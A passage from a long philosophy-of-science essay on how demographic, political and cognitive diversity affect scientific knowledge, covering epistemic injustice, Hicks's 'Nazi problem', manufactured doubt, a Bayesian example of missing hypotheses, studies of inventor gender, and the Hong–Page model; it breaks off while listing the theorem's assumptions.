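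Testimonial injustice can prevent uptake and tempered equality even when the forums work well. Suppose a panel member has found a flaw in a trial. The others let her speak, but out of prejudice they underestimate her competence, so they don't check the trial. The minutes still record that the panel considered her objection. It would not have been unjust to doubt her because her last three objections were careless, since tempered equality allows people to consider a person's record.

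In 2012 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described another problem, contributory injustice, in which marginalised people already have the concepts they need but listeners wilfully keep using their own prejudiced ones. Carmita Wood's case was different, because she could not explain why she had left her job at Cornell when the concept of sexual harassment was not yet available to her. Contributory injustice would occur on the imaginary blood-pressure team if the former bus driver's colleagues believed her account but insisted on classing her as "non-compliant", along with patients who forgot their pills. The team would then lose a distinction that she had already explained.

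Rejecting a group's concept is not always unjust. Some patients and doctors use the term "chronic Lyme disease" for long-lasting symptoms that they attribute to a persistent infection. Most specialists reject this explanation, partly because randomised trials found that long courses of antibiotics brought no lasting benefit. Specialists respond to criticism as Longino requires if they explain this to patients and consider their replies, but not if they dismiss the symptoms themselves.

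Carla Fehr gives an example of epistemic free-riding in which a department benefits from outsiders on insecure contracts. Her example is awkward for anyone who defends inclusion only because it improves knowledge, because a few badly paid outsiders might supply much of the improvement. For instance, a biologist on a one-year contract might publish a criticism of how her colleagues interpret the behaviour of female animals. They could use her idea for the rest of their careers, even though she would have to look for another job.

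Bueter reports that women in higher education work on part-time or fixed-term contracts more often than men, and argues that diversity gives a scientific community an epistemic advantage only to the extent that it is epistemically just. Fehr's example counts against this as a strict rule, because the biologist's colleagues do learn from her. But they would probably learn more if her job were secure. She has a reason not to criticise a professor who will decide whether to renew her contract, and if he ignores her criticism, she may leave before she can press him for an answer.

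## Which viewpoints have a claim to be heard

Prejudice can stop a community from hearing good critics, but a community that welcomes every critic may give posts to people with repugnant or baseless views. Longino writes that scientists must cultivate dissenting voices as well as tolerate them, because people with different values notice different assumptions. This reasoning seems to apply to racists as much as to feminists.

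### Hicks's dilemma

Longino's reasoning seems to imply that a genetics department whose members all believe in racial equality should recruit a Nazi geneticist, since a Nazi would question assumptions that nobody else there questions. The philosopher Dan Hicks published this objection in 2011 as the "Nazi problem". Hicks (2023) credits it to Natalia Baeza, who raised it in a graduate seminar at Notre Dame in about 2007.

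One reply is that Longino could exclude Nazis by requiring participants to act in good faith. In Bueter's account, Hicks argues that Longino's norms rest on two values. Formal egalitarianism gives all members of a community the same standing whatever their race, gender or class, and liberal pluralism accepts that people can disagree without being irrational. A Nazi rejects both values, and so could only pretend to follow the norms.

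Hicks argues that this requirement would also exclude some feminists. Standpoint theorists think some standpoints are better than others, so it seems they cannot sincerely treat all standpoints as equal. Some religious feminists think men and women have different rights and duties. Hicks's example is the Islamic feminist al-Faruqi, who defended traditional roles in which women care for the family and men provide for it. Longino's account therefore needs the good-faith requirement to exclude Nazis, but the requirement would exclude some feminists too.

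Kristina Rolin thinks Longino's norms can already exclude the Nazi. She argues, in a passage Hicks quotes in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, that tempered equality does not tolerate racist and sexist ideologies, because they undermine people's intellectual authority out of prejudice. Bueter keeps the good-faith requirement and accepts that it would exclude anyone who denies equal standing to people of different genders, even if they call themselves feminists. But she would not exclude standpoint theorists, because tempered equality lets authority vary with expertise, and someone who has thought critically about her own experience may have expertise on some subjects. Conti Lorenzo does not see Longino's openness to any theory that meets the four norms as a weakness.

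Bueter is convincing about standpoint theorists if people earn the extra authority through what they know rather than the group they belong to. She is harsher than necessary on religious feminists. An economist who believes that husbands should provide for their families can still treat her female colleagues as equals and answer their criticism of her work. If good faith only requires people to behave like this in their research, the economist can stay. But so can a racist who is polite to his colleagues and answers technical objections, so the dilemma returns.

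The history of behaviour genetics suggests that this difficulty is real. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that dogmatists cannot keep pretending to answer criticism for long, and that scientists may ignore them once the pretence fails. Hicks replies by citing the sociologist Aaron Panofsky's account of what happened after the psychologist Arthur Jensen published a notorious article on IQ and race in 1969. Many behaviour geneticists disliked the controversy, but they united against critics who attacked their whole field. They have since adopted new methods and, at least nominally, given up the strongest claims about heredity. Many critics find these changes inadequate, but the changes allow researchers on race and intelligence to say that they respond to criticism.

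Hicks gives a moral answer: "The problem with Nazis is that they are Nazis." In *Pernicious diversity*, Hicks proposes that funders, journals and professional societies demand stronger reasons before supporting research that explains racial inequality by innate differences. The more harm the research might do, the stronger the reasons would have to be. Hicks does not call for a ban on such research, but accepts that the proposal means taking sides on a controversial idea of equality.

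This is a good reason not to recruit Nazis, but it is not an epistemic one. However, the epistemic argument may not require recruiting them. A community learns most from an objection when it first hears it. Biologists have argued about claims of racial superiority for well over a century, and they can consult that debate without hiring someone to reopen it.

### Justified values instead of varied ones

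Kristen Intemann denies that science needs a variety of values, so she sees no need to balance feminists with sexists. She thinks sexist values harm science because they are unjustified, while feminist values are better supported and so do not harm it. She does want research communities to include people from different social locations, whose experiences differ.

Bueter objects that Intemann still has to justify feminist values. Most feminists agree that gender equality is good, but their agreement does not prove it, and a Marxist feminist and a liberal one may disagree about what equality requires. People who reject these values may also distrust research based on them.

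In 2016 Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín compared feminist values with commercial ones in medical research. A company can profit from a drug that only appears to work, but it is useless to people who want to improve women's health, so feminist values should conflict with the truth less often. Bueter replies that this depends on the incentives. If companies could make money only from drugs that were safe and effective, the profit motive would favour the truth too. Intemann and de Melo-Martín also argue that commercial values unfairly put some people's interests first. Bueter agrees, but notes that this argument assumes the egalitarian values they need to justify.

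Evidence can discredit some values without showing which of the others are right. Someone who thinks women should stay out of engineering because they are bad at mathematics ought to reconsider on learning that they are not. Clough and Loges argue in *Racist Value Judgments as Objectively False Beliefs* that racist value judgements have factual content that is false. Their argument works against a racist who appeals to facts about ability, but not against one who simply wants his own group to be in charge.

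### Which criticism deserves an answer

A community also has to decide which criticisms to answer, whoever makes them. Lari's distinction between debates within a field and debates about its aims helps, because a criticism can be irrelevant to the first and still deserve an answer in the second.

For example, the economist Günseli Berik points out that statistical studies of wages show discrimination only as a gap that nothing else explains. She wants economists to do fieldwork in factories to see how discrimination happens. Lari thinks that because Berik is questioning the aims of economics, economists owe her a reply but need not agree with her. They could answer that sociologists already have the skills for fieldwork and should do it instead. Critics, in turn, should not keep repeating an objection after an adequate reply, and a large group of critics should not expect a few researchers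 to answer all of them.

Lari's rules assume that critics want an answer, but some want only to delay agreement. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. In 1969, an executive at one of them wrote, "Doubt is our product." Fossil-fuel companies and sympathetic think tanks later used similar methods against climate science.

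In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that such dissent can damage research itself. Climate scientists have had to spend time on objections they had already answered, and some may soften their conclusions or avoid a topic for fear of personal attacks. Biddle and Leuschner gave four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences for society.
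2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It protects producers from the cost of needless regulation by exposing the public to greater danger.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall mostly on different people.

A report that used discredited methods to deny global warming would meet all four conditions. Farmers in Bangladesh might lose their land if governments wrongly believed it, while the owners of oil companies would bear much of the loss if governments wrongly ignored it.

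The last condition is important because critics are sometimes right to challenge the standards. AIDS activists rejected the accepted rules for drug trials, and a ban on dissent that breaks the rules would have silenced them. Their dissent does not meet Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, however, because they and their friends would have suffered if they had been wrong. The conditions do not cover some kinds of manufactured doubt. Tobacco companies paid for competent research into other causes of lung cancer, such as heredity, which drew attention away from smoking without breaking any scientific standard. Modellers have since simulated this strategy with industry-funded agents.

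Intemann and de Melo-Martín doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent. A critic's motives are hard to establish, and scientists often disagree about whether a study meets their standards. A rule against harmful dissent might therefore discourage good dissent too. They recommend asking why misleading dissent persuades people. They think one reason is that the public often has little cause to trust scientists. Another is that politicians treat disputes about values as if science could settle them, which gives opponents of a policy a motive to attack the science.

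Their caution is sensible where a rule would silence people, but less sensible when a journal decides what to publish. An editor can reject a paper for repeating a refuted argument without knowing who paid for it. Editors also need to require authors to disclose their funding, because readers cannot otherwise tell when, for example, one industry has paid for twenty sound studies of causes of cancer other than smoking.

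### Conservatives in social psychology

Political diversity is a kind of value diversity, and some psychologists think their own field has too little of it. José Duarte and five colleagues, including Jonathan Haidt and Philip Tetlock, argued this in 2015 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They cited a survey of social psychologists in which only 6 per cent described themselves as conservative overall, and more than a third were at least somewhat inclined to prefer a liberal job candidate to an equally qualified conservative. Duarte and colleagues attributed the imbalance to discrimination, a hostile atmosphere and conservatives' own career choices.

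Their argument closely resembles Longino's. They thought that liberal psychologists had built shared values into their questions and methods without noticing. One study, for instance, classed people as denying "environmental realities" if they doubted that a major ecological catastrophe was coming soon, which is a prediction, not an established fact. Psychologists had also often reported that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals, but they had mostly asked about groups associated with the political left. When researchers also asked about groups on the right, such as Christian fundamentalists, liberals disliked those groups about as much as conservatives disliked groups on the left.

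Dozens of psychologists replied in the same issue. Thomas Kessler and colleagues argued that psychology needed more varied test materials rather than politically varied researchers. They had a point, since a researcher who asks about groups from across the political spectrum will correct the error about prejudice whatever her own views. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen objected that a field full of Democrats need not lean left by international standards. Michał Bilewicz and colleagues compared social psychologists in Western countries with those in formerly communist ones, and concluded that the complaint of liberal bias was centred on America.

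Duarte and colleagues are also some evidence against their own argument, because none of the six identified as conservative. As in primatology, people can notice a shared assumption without belonging to the missing group. But this does not show that they notice it as early or as often as its members would.

In 2020, Diego Reinero and colleagues examined 194 psychology papers whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate, and found no evidence that findings with a liberal slant were less likely to hold up. This makes it less likely that liberal bias has led to many chance results, but replication cannot detect a biased question. A researcher who repeats a survey that asks only about left-leaning groups will get the same misleading answer.

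### Same data, different politics

Evidence that researchers' politics affect their results would strengthen the case for political diversity. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for such evidence in an earlier experiment, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

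Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. Their average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 respectively. The two groups differed more clearly in their extreme results, with statistically significant negative effects making up 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates but only 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau put the gap between the averages at 0.085, which is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all adjusted estimates. Five choices, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, accounted for about two-thirds of this gap.

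Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect was not robust because it depended on the adjustment for discipline. If only one team has a certain mix of disciplines, the adjustment attributes everything unusual about its results to that mix, so those results can't help show whether ideology matters. This effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

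In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They have a reason to adjust for discipline, which may affect both a researcher's politics and methods. But a result that depends on four teams is weak evidence. Nine anti-immigration teams are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of ideology.

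It is also unclear which answer each side should have wanted. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

Even a robust effect would not show that political diversity makes research more accurate. Borjas and Breznau did not compare politically mixed teams with uniform ones, and nobody can check the estimates against the true effect of immigration, which is unknown. Other participants, who did not know whose work they were judging, rated the moderate teams' methods highest, which could equally be an argument for hiring moderates. Selterman (2026) nevertheless used the study in *Scientists Are People* to illustrate the risk of ideological bias. The article appeared on the blog of Heterodox Academy, which Haidt co-founded and which campaigns for viewpoint diversity in universities.

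### Government demands on universities

By then the US government was also pressing universities for viewpoint diversity. In a letter in April 2025, the Trump administration told Harvard to have an outside body audit every department for viewpoint diversity. Any department that failed would have to hire enough new staff to correct this. In the same letter, the administration told Harvard to close its diversity programmes and stop considering race or sex in hiring. When Harvard refused, the government froze more than $2 billion in research grants. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was illegal, and the government appealed. In October the administration offered nine universities preferential access to funding if they signed a "compact" that included a commitment to a wide range of viewpoints on campus. MIT was the first to refuse, and most of the others followed.

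The administration argued that universities had shut out conservatives while relying partly on public money, and that students and research suffered when one ideology dominated. Harvard replied that no government should decide what a private university teaches or whom it hires. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that scientific merit alone should determine research funding. Lisa Siraganian argued in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors that valuing viewpoints for their variety works against the pursuit of truth, because scholars should judge a view by the reasons for it.

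Siraganian's objection applies to anyone who would give every view equal space, but it is less effective against Duarte and colleagues, who valued political variety as a way to find errors. Longino's norms provide a stronger objection to the government's methods. She requires consensus to come from argument and not from political power, and a department that hires someone to keep its grants has not been persuaded by argument. The administration had also taken sides in scholarly disputes. Hicks notes that an executive order of March 2025 criticised a museum exhibit for promoting the view that race is a social construct.

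Departments that reject conservatives for being conservative violate the same norm. The government could have tried to stop such discrimination where it found evidence of it, without requiring a particular mix of opinions. This would have given conservatives a fair chance of a post, but it might not have changed the make-up of departments much if few apply.

### Demographic and political diversity compared

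The administration wanted more political diversity and fewer efforts to increase demographic diversity, while many universities had done the opposite. Both positions might seem inconsistent, because the argument about shared assumptions applies to any group that is rare in a field and thinks differently about its subject. Someone who uses it to explain why primatology gained from the arrival of women has to take it seriously when Duarte and colleagues apply it to conservatives in social psychology, and the reverse is also true.

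Standpoint theorists have a principled reason to treat conservatives differently from people with little power in society. They attribute an epistemic advantage to the less powerful, and American conservatives are not powerless, even though few of them teach psychology. But that advantage concerns knowledge of how power works. A field's blind spots depend on who is missing from it, and conservatives add to what Steel and colleagues call normic diversity in a department where nearly everyone is liberal.

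Political diversity is by definition diversity of values and beliefs. Demographic diversity brings different values less reliably, but it can bring experience that political diversity does not. For example, a liberal and a conservative who have never needed a wheelchair may both fail to notice that a clinic has no ramp. Political views are also easier to fake than demographic traits, and reserving a post for a conservative gives applicants a reason to call themselves one.

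Political views often include factual claims, and some of these are false. A climatology department has no reason to hire someone who denies that the planet is warming just because many voters agree with him. It also has no reason to reject a conservative who accepts the evidence, and she may notice sooner than her colleagues when a paper presents a preference for strict regulation as a scientific finding.

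The epistemic argument cannot favour either political or demographic diversity across all of science, but it can favour one of them in a particular project. A team with no conservatives that studies how people judge their political opponents has more to gain from adding one than from adding another liberal of a different ethnicity. A team that studies why black women in the United States die more often in childbirth than white women probably has more to gain from members who have been patients in the same hospitals. People may still argue for giving priority to groups that universities once excluded by law or custom, but that argument rests on fairness.

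## Alternative hypotheses and the questions a field leaves unasked

A research team can test every proposed explanation fairly and still go wrong because nobody has proposed the right one. Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, bases an argument about who does science on this possibility. Whereas Longino's argument concerns assumptions that affect how scientists read the evidence, Okruhlik grants, for the sake of argument, that they read it without any bias.

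### Choosing the best of a biased set

Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists cannot compare a hypothesis with every possible rival, but only with rivals that someone has proposed and developed far enough to test.
2. Social factors influence which hypotheses people propose.
3. If all the proposed hypotheses share a bias, the one that does best in testing has it too, however well scientists do the testing.

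Okruhlik imagines a series of theories about female behaviour, all proposed by men in a deeply sexist society. Even if the theories disagree about a great deal and scientists choose rationally between them at every stage, the theory they choose will still be sexist, and it will look better supported with each test it passes.

Testing can reject a bad hypothesis but cannot supply a missing one, so it cannot filter out all the influence of values on the choice of hypotheses, contrary to what defenders of the value-free ideal expect. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that underdetermination rarely matters in practice, since scientists seldom have even two credible theories to choose from and can usually find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik accepts this description but uses it against Laudan, arguing that if there are so few candidates, it matters a lot why those theories were considered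 and others were not.

One of her examples, taken from Donna Haraway, is an experiment on rhesus monkeys by the primatologist C. R. Carpenter. He thought that dominant males kept order in a group, so he removed them to see what would happen. He never removed other animals for comparison, so disorder after the removal could mean either that the group needed its dominant males or that it would have suffered from losing any familiar member.

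The argument works only if every candidate theory shares the bias, so a single exception defeats it. It is also stronger in some fields than in others. *Biology and Society* (1998), a book review in the journal *Dialogue*, objects that Okruhlik's examples often involve extreme underdetermination. Where data are plentiful, a set of bad theories will usually make bad predictions, and scientists will look for others.

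Repeated failure does not always have this effect. Okruhlik retells the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling's account of nineteenth-century attempts to explain why women were less intelligent than men. Brain size seemed a promising measure until someone noticed that, by that measure, elephants were more intelligent than people. Women did better on brain size relative to body size, so researchers dropped that measure too. They then settled on the frontal lobes, which they thought were larger in men, until newer work located intelligence in the parietal lobes, which they had thought were larger in women. They re-examined the data and decided that women's parietal lobes were smaller after all. This was bad testing, which Okruhlik sets aside in the main argument, but one hypothesis after another failed without anyone giving up the assumption that women were less intelligent.

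### A Bayesian example

The imaginary blood-pressure team shows how much a missing hypothesis can matter. Suppose the team has thought of two reasons why patients give up the drug: they cannot afford it, or they forget to take it. It gives each a probability of 0.5. The team then finds in the insurance records that most of these patients kept collecting their other medicines. It judges that this pattern had a probability of 0.2 if cost was the reason, but only 0.05 if forgetfulness was, because forgetful people would miss their other medicines too.

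Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities given data. The team multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the data) by the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The cost hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the forgetfulness hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the final probability of the cost hypothesis is 0.1 ÷ 0.125 = 0.8. The team recommends a lower price.

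The former bus driver then joins and suggests that a side effect makes the drug impossible to take at work. Her colleagues give this hypothesis a prior probability of 0.2 and lower the other two to 0.4 each. If she is right, the pattern in the records has a probability of 0.6, since patients would have no reason to stop their other medicines.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the data | Product | Final probability |
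|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Forgetfulness | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Side effect | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The records have not changed, and the team's first calculation was correct. Cost is still four times as probable as forgetfulness, but its probability of 0.8 assumed that one of the two explanations was true.

More data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Suppose a second insurer's records independently show the same pattern. If the team considers only two hypotheses, the probability that cost is the explanation rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. If it considers all three, that probability falls to about 0.18, and the probability that the side effect is the explanation rises to about 0.81.

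A careful team could avoid being too sure about cost by reserving some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. But the team could not properly update that probability, because nobody can say how probable the records are under an unspecified explanation.

Considering a poor alternative does little damage compared with dismissing a good one. If the probability of the records given the side effect had been only 0.01, cost would still have ended with a probability of 0.78, although testing the side effect might have wasted time. If the bus driver's colleagues had given her suggestion a prior probability of 0.02, it would have reached only 0.09, and they would have kept believing that cost was the explanation.

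### Theories nobody has thought of

In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015), the philosopher Kyle Stanford restates his earlier argument that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported well. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and build the same parts in the child. He did not develop the alternative that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too. The theories have improved, but he sees no reason to think that scientists have become more imaginative.

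Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that communities may have improved even if individuals have not, because they are much larger and better connected. Stanford answers that scientists now have less freedom to be unorthodox. Until the mid-nineteenth century, people with private wealth or a patron did most research, and their livelihood did not depend on other scientists' opinion of them. Professional scientists need their colleagues' approval to get a post and, since the Second World War, to win grants. The physicist Luis Alvarez wrote that no group of peers would have approved his large bubble chamber, a device for recording the tracks of particles. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented medical studies more highly when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence.

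These are good reasons to expect professional scientists to be cautious. But science as a whole may still produce at least as many alternatives as it used to, because it now employs far more people.

Stanford's history is a problem for anyone who equates demographic with cognitive diversity. The gentlemen amateurs were nearly all well-off men, yet he thinks their thinking was more varied than that of the professionals who replaced them. Still, financial independence protects people who have unpopular ideas without helping them think of ideas that would never occur to anyone in their social circle. Darwin had private means and no employer to please, but he attributed what he saw as men's mental superiority to the fighting and hunting of their male ancestors.

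Looking for radically different theories can be worthwhile even if the search fails. A theory deserves more confidence after beating ten serious rivals than after beating one, because it is less likely that a better alternative has been missed. People who believe that our best theories are roughly true may be tempted to see little point in the search, as Dellsén discusses in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*

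### How a choice of topic affects the evidence

When researchers overlook a hypothesis, they may also fail to collect the data needed to test it. *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal* (Elliott and McKaughan 2009) illustrates this with research on pollution. Toxicologists often assume that a poison has a threshold, a dose below which it does nothing. Suppose they give rats 10, 50 or 250 milligrams of a solvent a day and see harm only at the two higher doses. They will place the threshold between 10 and 50 milligrams and see no reason to try a tenth of a milligram. All their results will fit the threshold model. A researcher who suspects that the solvent acts like a hormone, and so might have effects in minute amounts, will test the tiny dose and may find harm the others missed.

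Doctors used to think that lead had not harmed children who had no symptoms of poisoning. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the milk teeth of such children in Massachusetts and found that those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests. The diversity that helps in cases like this is cognitive. Needleman was a doctor with a new way of measuring exposure, and his social category had no obvious part in the discovery.

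Bueter uses such cases to support what she calls the argument from blind spots. She argues that the topics scientists choose determine which rival theories they develop and which data they gather, and that both affect how well supported a theory looks. This contradicts the value-free ideal's assumption that scientists' choice of topics does not affect how they judge theories. Requiring scientists to consider all the relevant evidence would not solve the problem. The toxicologists, for example, had no reason to regard the low doses as relevant until someone proposed a model that made them so.

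As a defender of the ideal can point out, scientists can still judge the available evidence without bias, and need only add that it is incomplete. But the public and regulators act on the conclusion, and they cannot correct for a gap that nobody has identified. Every field has gaps because nobody can study everything, but Bueter is worried about gaps that consistently fall where marginalised people would have wanted answers. Whether gaps follow this pattern depends partly on whether different people choose different questions.

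### Who invents for women

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, looked for such a difference among inventors. They used text-indexing software from the US National Library of Medicine to label about 440,000 American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010 as focused on women's health, men's health or neither. Patents from all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams. For teams with a female majority the figure was 18 per cent, according to the news agency AFP.

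The difference is smaller in absolute terms. An earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), found that the share of patents focused on women rose from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 per cent over the period. If 12 patents in 100 focus on women, a 35 per cent increase adds about four more. In *Too Few Women Get to Invent*, Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women.

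The gap may arise partly because more women work in fields such as gynaecology. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when the researchers compared inventors within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Women may also do more work in which the patient's sex matters, whether male or female. IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented*, from the business school where Samila works, reports that female inventors were more likely than male ones to focus on the health of either sex.

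Who leads the team also matters. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), by the same researchers, found that when the share of female inventors in an area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. This held only for teams that women led, and having more women in supporting roles made no difference. A company that hires women as junior researchers on projects that men have already chosen should therefore not expect new questions.

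The finding about leaders could also arise if companies tend to put women in charge of projects on women's health. The 2019 paper warns that the link between inventors' gender and their inventions may not be causal, and that men also study women's diseases. Koning's figure of 6,500 missing inventions assumes that the link is causal and that the additional women would have chosen their projects much as existing female inventors did.

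Koning suggests that race has similar effects and gives one inventor as an example, which is much weaker evidence than 440,000 patents. Patricia Bath, the first black woman to receive a US medical patent, invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that blindness was twice as common among black Americans as among white ones.

### Who analyses sex and gender

Okruhlik's argument is about the hypotheses that researchers consider once they have a topic, whereas the patents show what inventors work on. A closer test is whether people who study a disease ask if it differs between men and women. In *One and a half million medical papers*, Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017) used a specialist database to identify about 3,400 papers from 2008 to 2015 that included such an analysis.

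After adjusting for country, disease and medical specialty, the odds of an analysis were 1.66 times as high when the first author was a woman and 1.56 times as high when the last author, usually the senior researcher, was a woman. They were 3.14 times as high for all-female groups as for all-male ones. Without the adjustments, that last ratio was 3.87, so women's choice of field explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

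Such analyses were rare whoever wrote the paper. The unadjusted results imply that the database listed about 1.3 in every 1,000 papers by all-male groups and 5 in every 1,000 by all-female groups. Nielsen and colleagues checked 500 of the listed papers and found that 488 belonged there, but this check could not detect papers the database had missed. If women are more likely to mention sex or gender in a paper's abstract, the database would find more of their analyses and exaggerate the gap. The researchers also used software to infer gender from first names. When they looked up a sample of authors, 93 per cent of those classed as women were women. Random errors of this kind would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

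*The gender and geography of publishing* (2021), a newer study of leading medical and global health journals, had mixed results. Research articles with women as first and last authors were 2.4 times as likely as articles with men in both positions to discuss sex or gender when interpreting their findings. The confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 5.35, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. They were no more likely to contain an actual analysis by sex or gender, and articles with a woman in at least one of the two positions had 0.57 times the odds of containing one, compared with articles with men in both. The much larger study by Nielsen and colleagues deserves more weight, but its result may depend on what counts as an analysis.

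### Paying or training existing members

A field might be able to get new hypotheses by paying or training its existing members instead of adding new ones. Okruhlik accepts that men could have done the work of the feminist critics she discusses, but she replies that it is no accident that many of the new hypotheses appeared when women were gaining political power and academic posts. She also doubts that anyone could design the training in advance, since its designer would already have to know which assumptions to question.

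Her reply works for gaps that nobody has noticed. Once someone has noticed a gap, a rule may close it faster than recruitment. Since 2016 the US National Institutes of Health has expected grant applicants to take account of sex in studies of people and other vertebrates. Nicole Woitowich and colleagues compared papers from 2009 and 2019 in nine biological fields. The share that included both sexes rose from 28 to 49 per cent, but in eight of the fields the share that analysed the results by sex did not change. Recruiting women would not have made analysis by sex routine either, since even all-female groups seldom appeared in the database that Nielsen and colleagues used.

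Funders could also pay for research on unorthodox hypotheses without specifying the hypotheses themselves. If Stanford is right, ordinary peer review is a poor way to choose which to fund, because the reviewers are the colleagues who find such ideas implausible. The Health Research Council of New Zealand avoids some of this problem by awarding certain grants by lottery among proposals that meet its basic requirements. A lottery helps researchers who already have an unusual idea and fear that reviewers will reject it. It would not have led the epidemiologists on the blood-pressure team to think of bus routes without toilets, but talking to patients might have.

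## The Hong–Page model: diverse problem solvers against the best ones

The former bus driver helped the blood-pressure team because she had an idea that her colleagues lacked, although any of them would have scored higher than her in an epidemiology exam. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, use a mathematical model to compare choosing people for their ability with choosing them for their differences. Hong and Page imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 people picked at random. They found conditions under which the random group does better, and summarised this as "diversity trumps ability". They were writing about cognitive diversity, or differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, which they call functional diversity.

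### Searching a ring of solutions

The model has a landscape, a set of possible solutions that each have a value. Hong and Page use a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A point could stand for a petrol engine design, for example, and its value for the engine's efficiency. The agents are simple procedures that search for high values. Each agent has a heuristic, a rule for moving from one solution to another, which consists of three different step lengths between 1 and 12 in a fixed order. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such heuristics.

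For example, suppose a smaller ring has eight points, worth 40, 25, 70, 10, 55, 90, 30 and 60 in that order, and an agent has only two step lengths, 1 and 2. The agent starts at the first point, worth 40. The point one step ahead is worth only 25, but the point two steps ahead is worth 70, so the agent moves there. The next two points are worth 10 and 55, so it stops. The point worth 70 is a local optimum for this agent because none of its moves leads to anything better. An agent that could take three steps at once would go straight from there to the best point, worth 90.

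Agents in a group take turns searching. The first searches until it gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and the turns continue around the group until no agent can find an improvement. The group therefore stops only at a point that is a local optimum for every member. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page scored individual agents in the same way, then compared a group of the ten highest scorers with a group of ten agents chosen at random.

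In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random ones 85.6, but as groups the best agents scored 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. The random group also did better on average over 50 runs, and again when Hong and Page used larger groups or longer steps.

| Group size | Longest step | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
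|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Hong and Page measured the diversity of two heuristics as the share of positions where they differ. For example, (5, 6, 9) and (5, 9, 6) differ in two of their three positions, so their diversity is two-thirds. The table gives the average over all pairs in a group. The random group's lead shrank from about 2 points to 1 when the groups grew from ten agents to twenty, because the larger group of top scorers had to include less similar agents. The lead grew to about 2.6 points when agents could take steps of up to 20, which raised the number of possible heuristics to 6,840.

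The agents in this experiment differ little in ability, which favours the random group. Only 3 points separate the best of the 1,320 agents from the worst, so choosing at random lowers the group's average ability only slightly. Random choice would lower ability far more for an employer whose applicants include some who cannot do the job at all. Hong and Page require every agent to be reasonably competent, but people who cite the result often leave out this condition.

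### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was meant to explain the simulation. It concerns a finite set of solutions, of which exactly one is best, with a value of 1. All the agents agree about what each solution is worth. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches from a randomly chosen starting point, and any solution may be the starting point. The theorem makes these assumptions:

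1. An agent never moves to a worse solution, and once it has stopped, running it again changes nothing.
2. The problem is difficult: no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. The agents are diverse: for every solution except the best one, at least one agent would move away from it.
4. One agent has a higher average than all the others.

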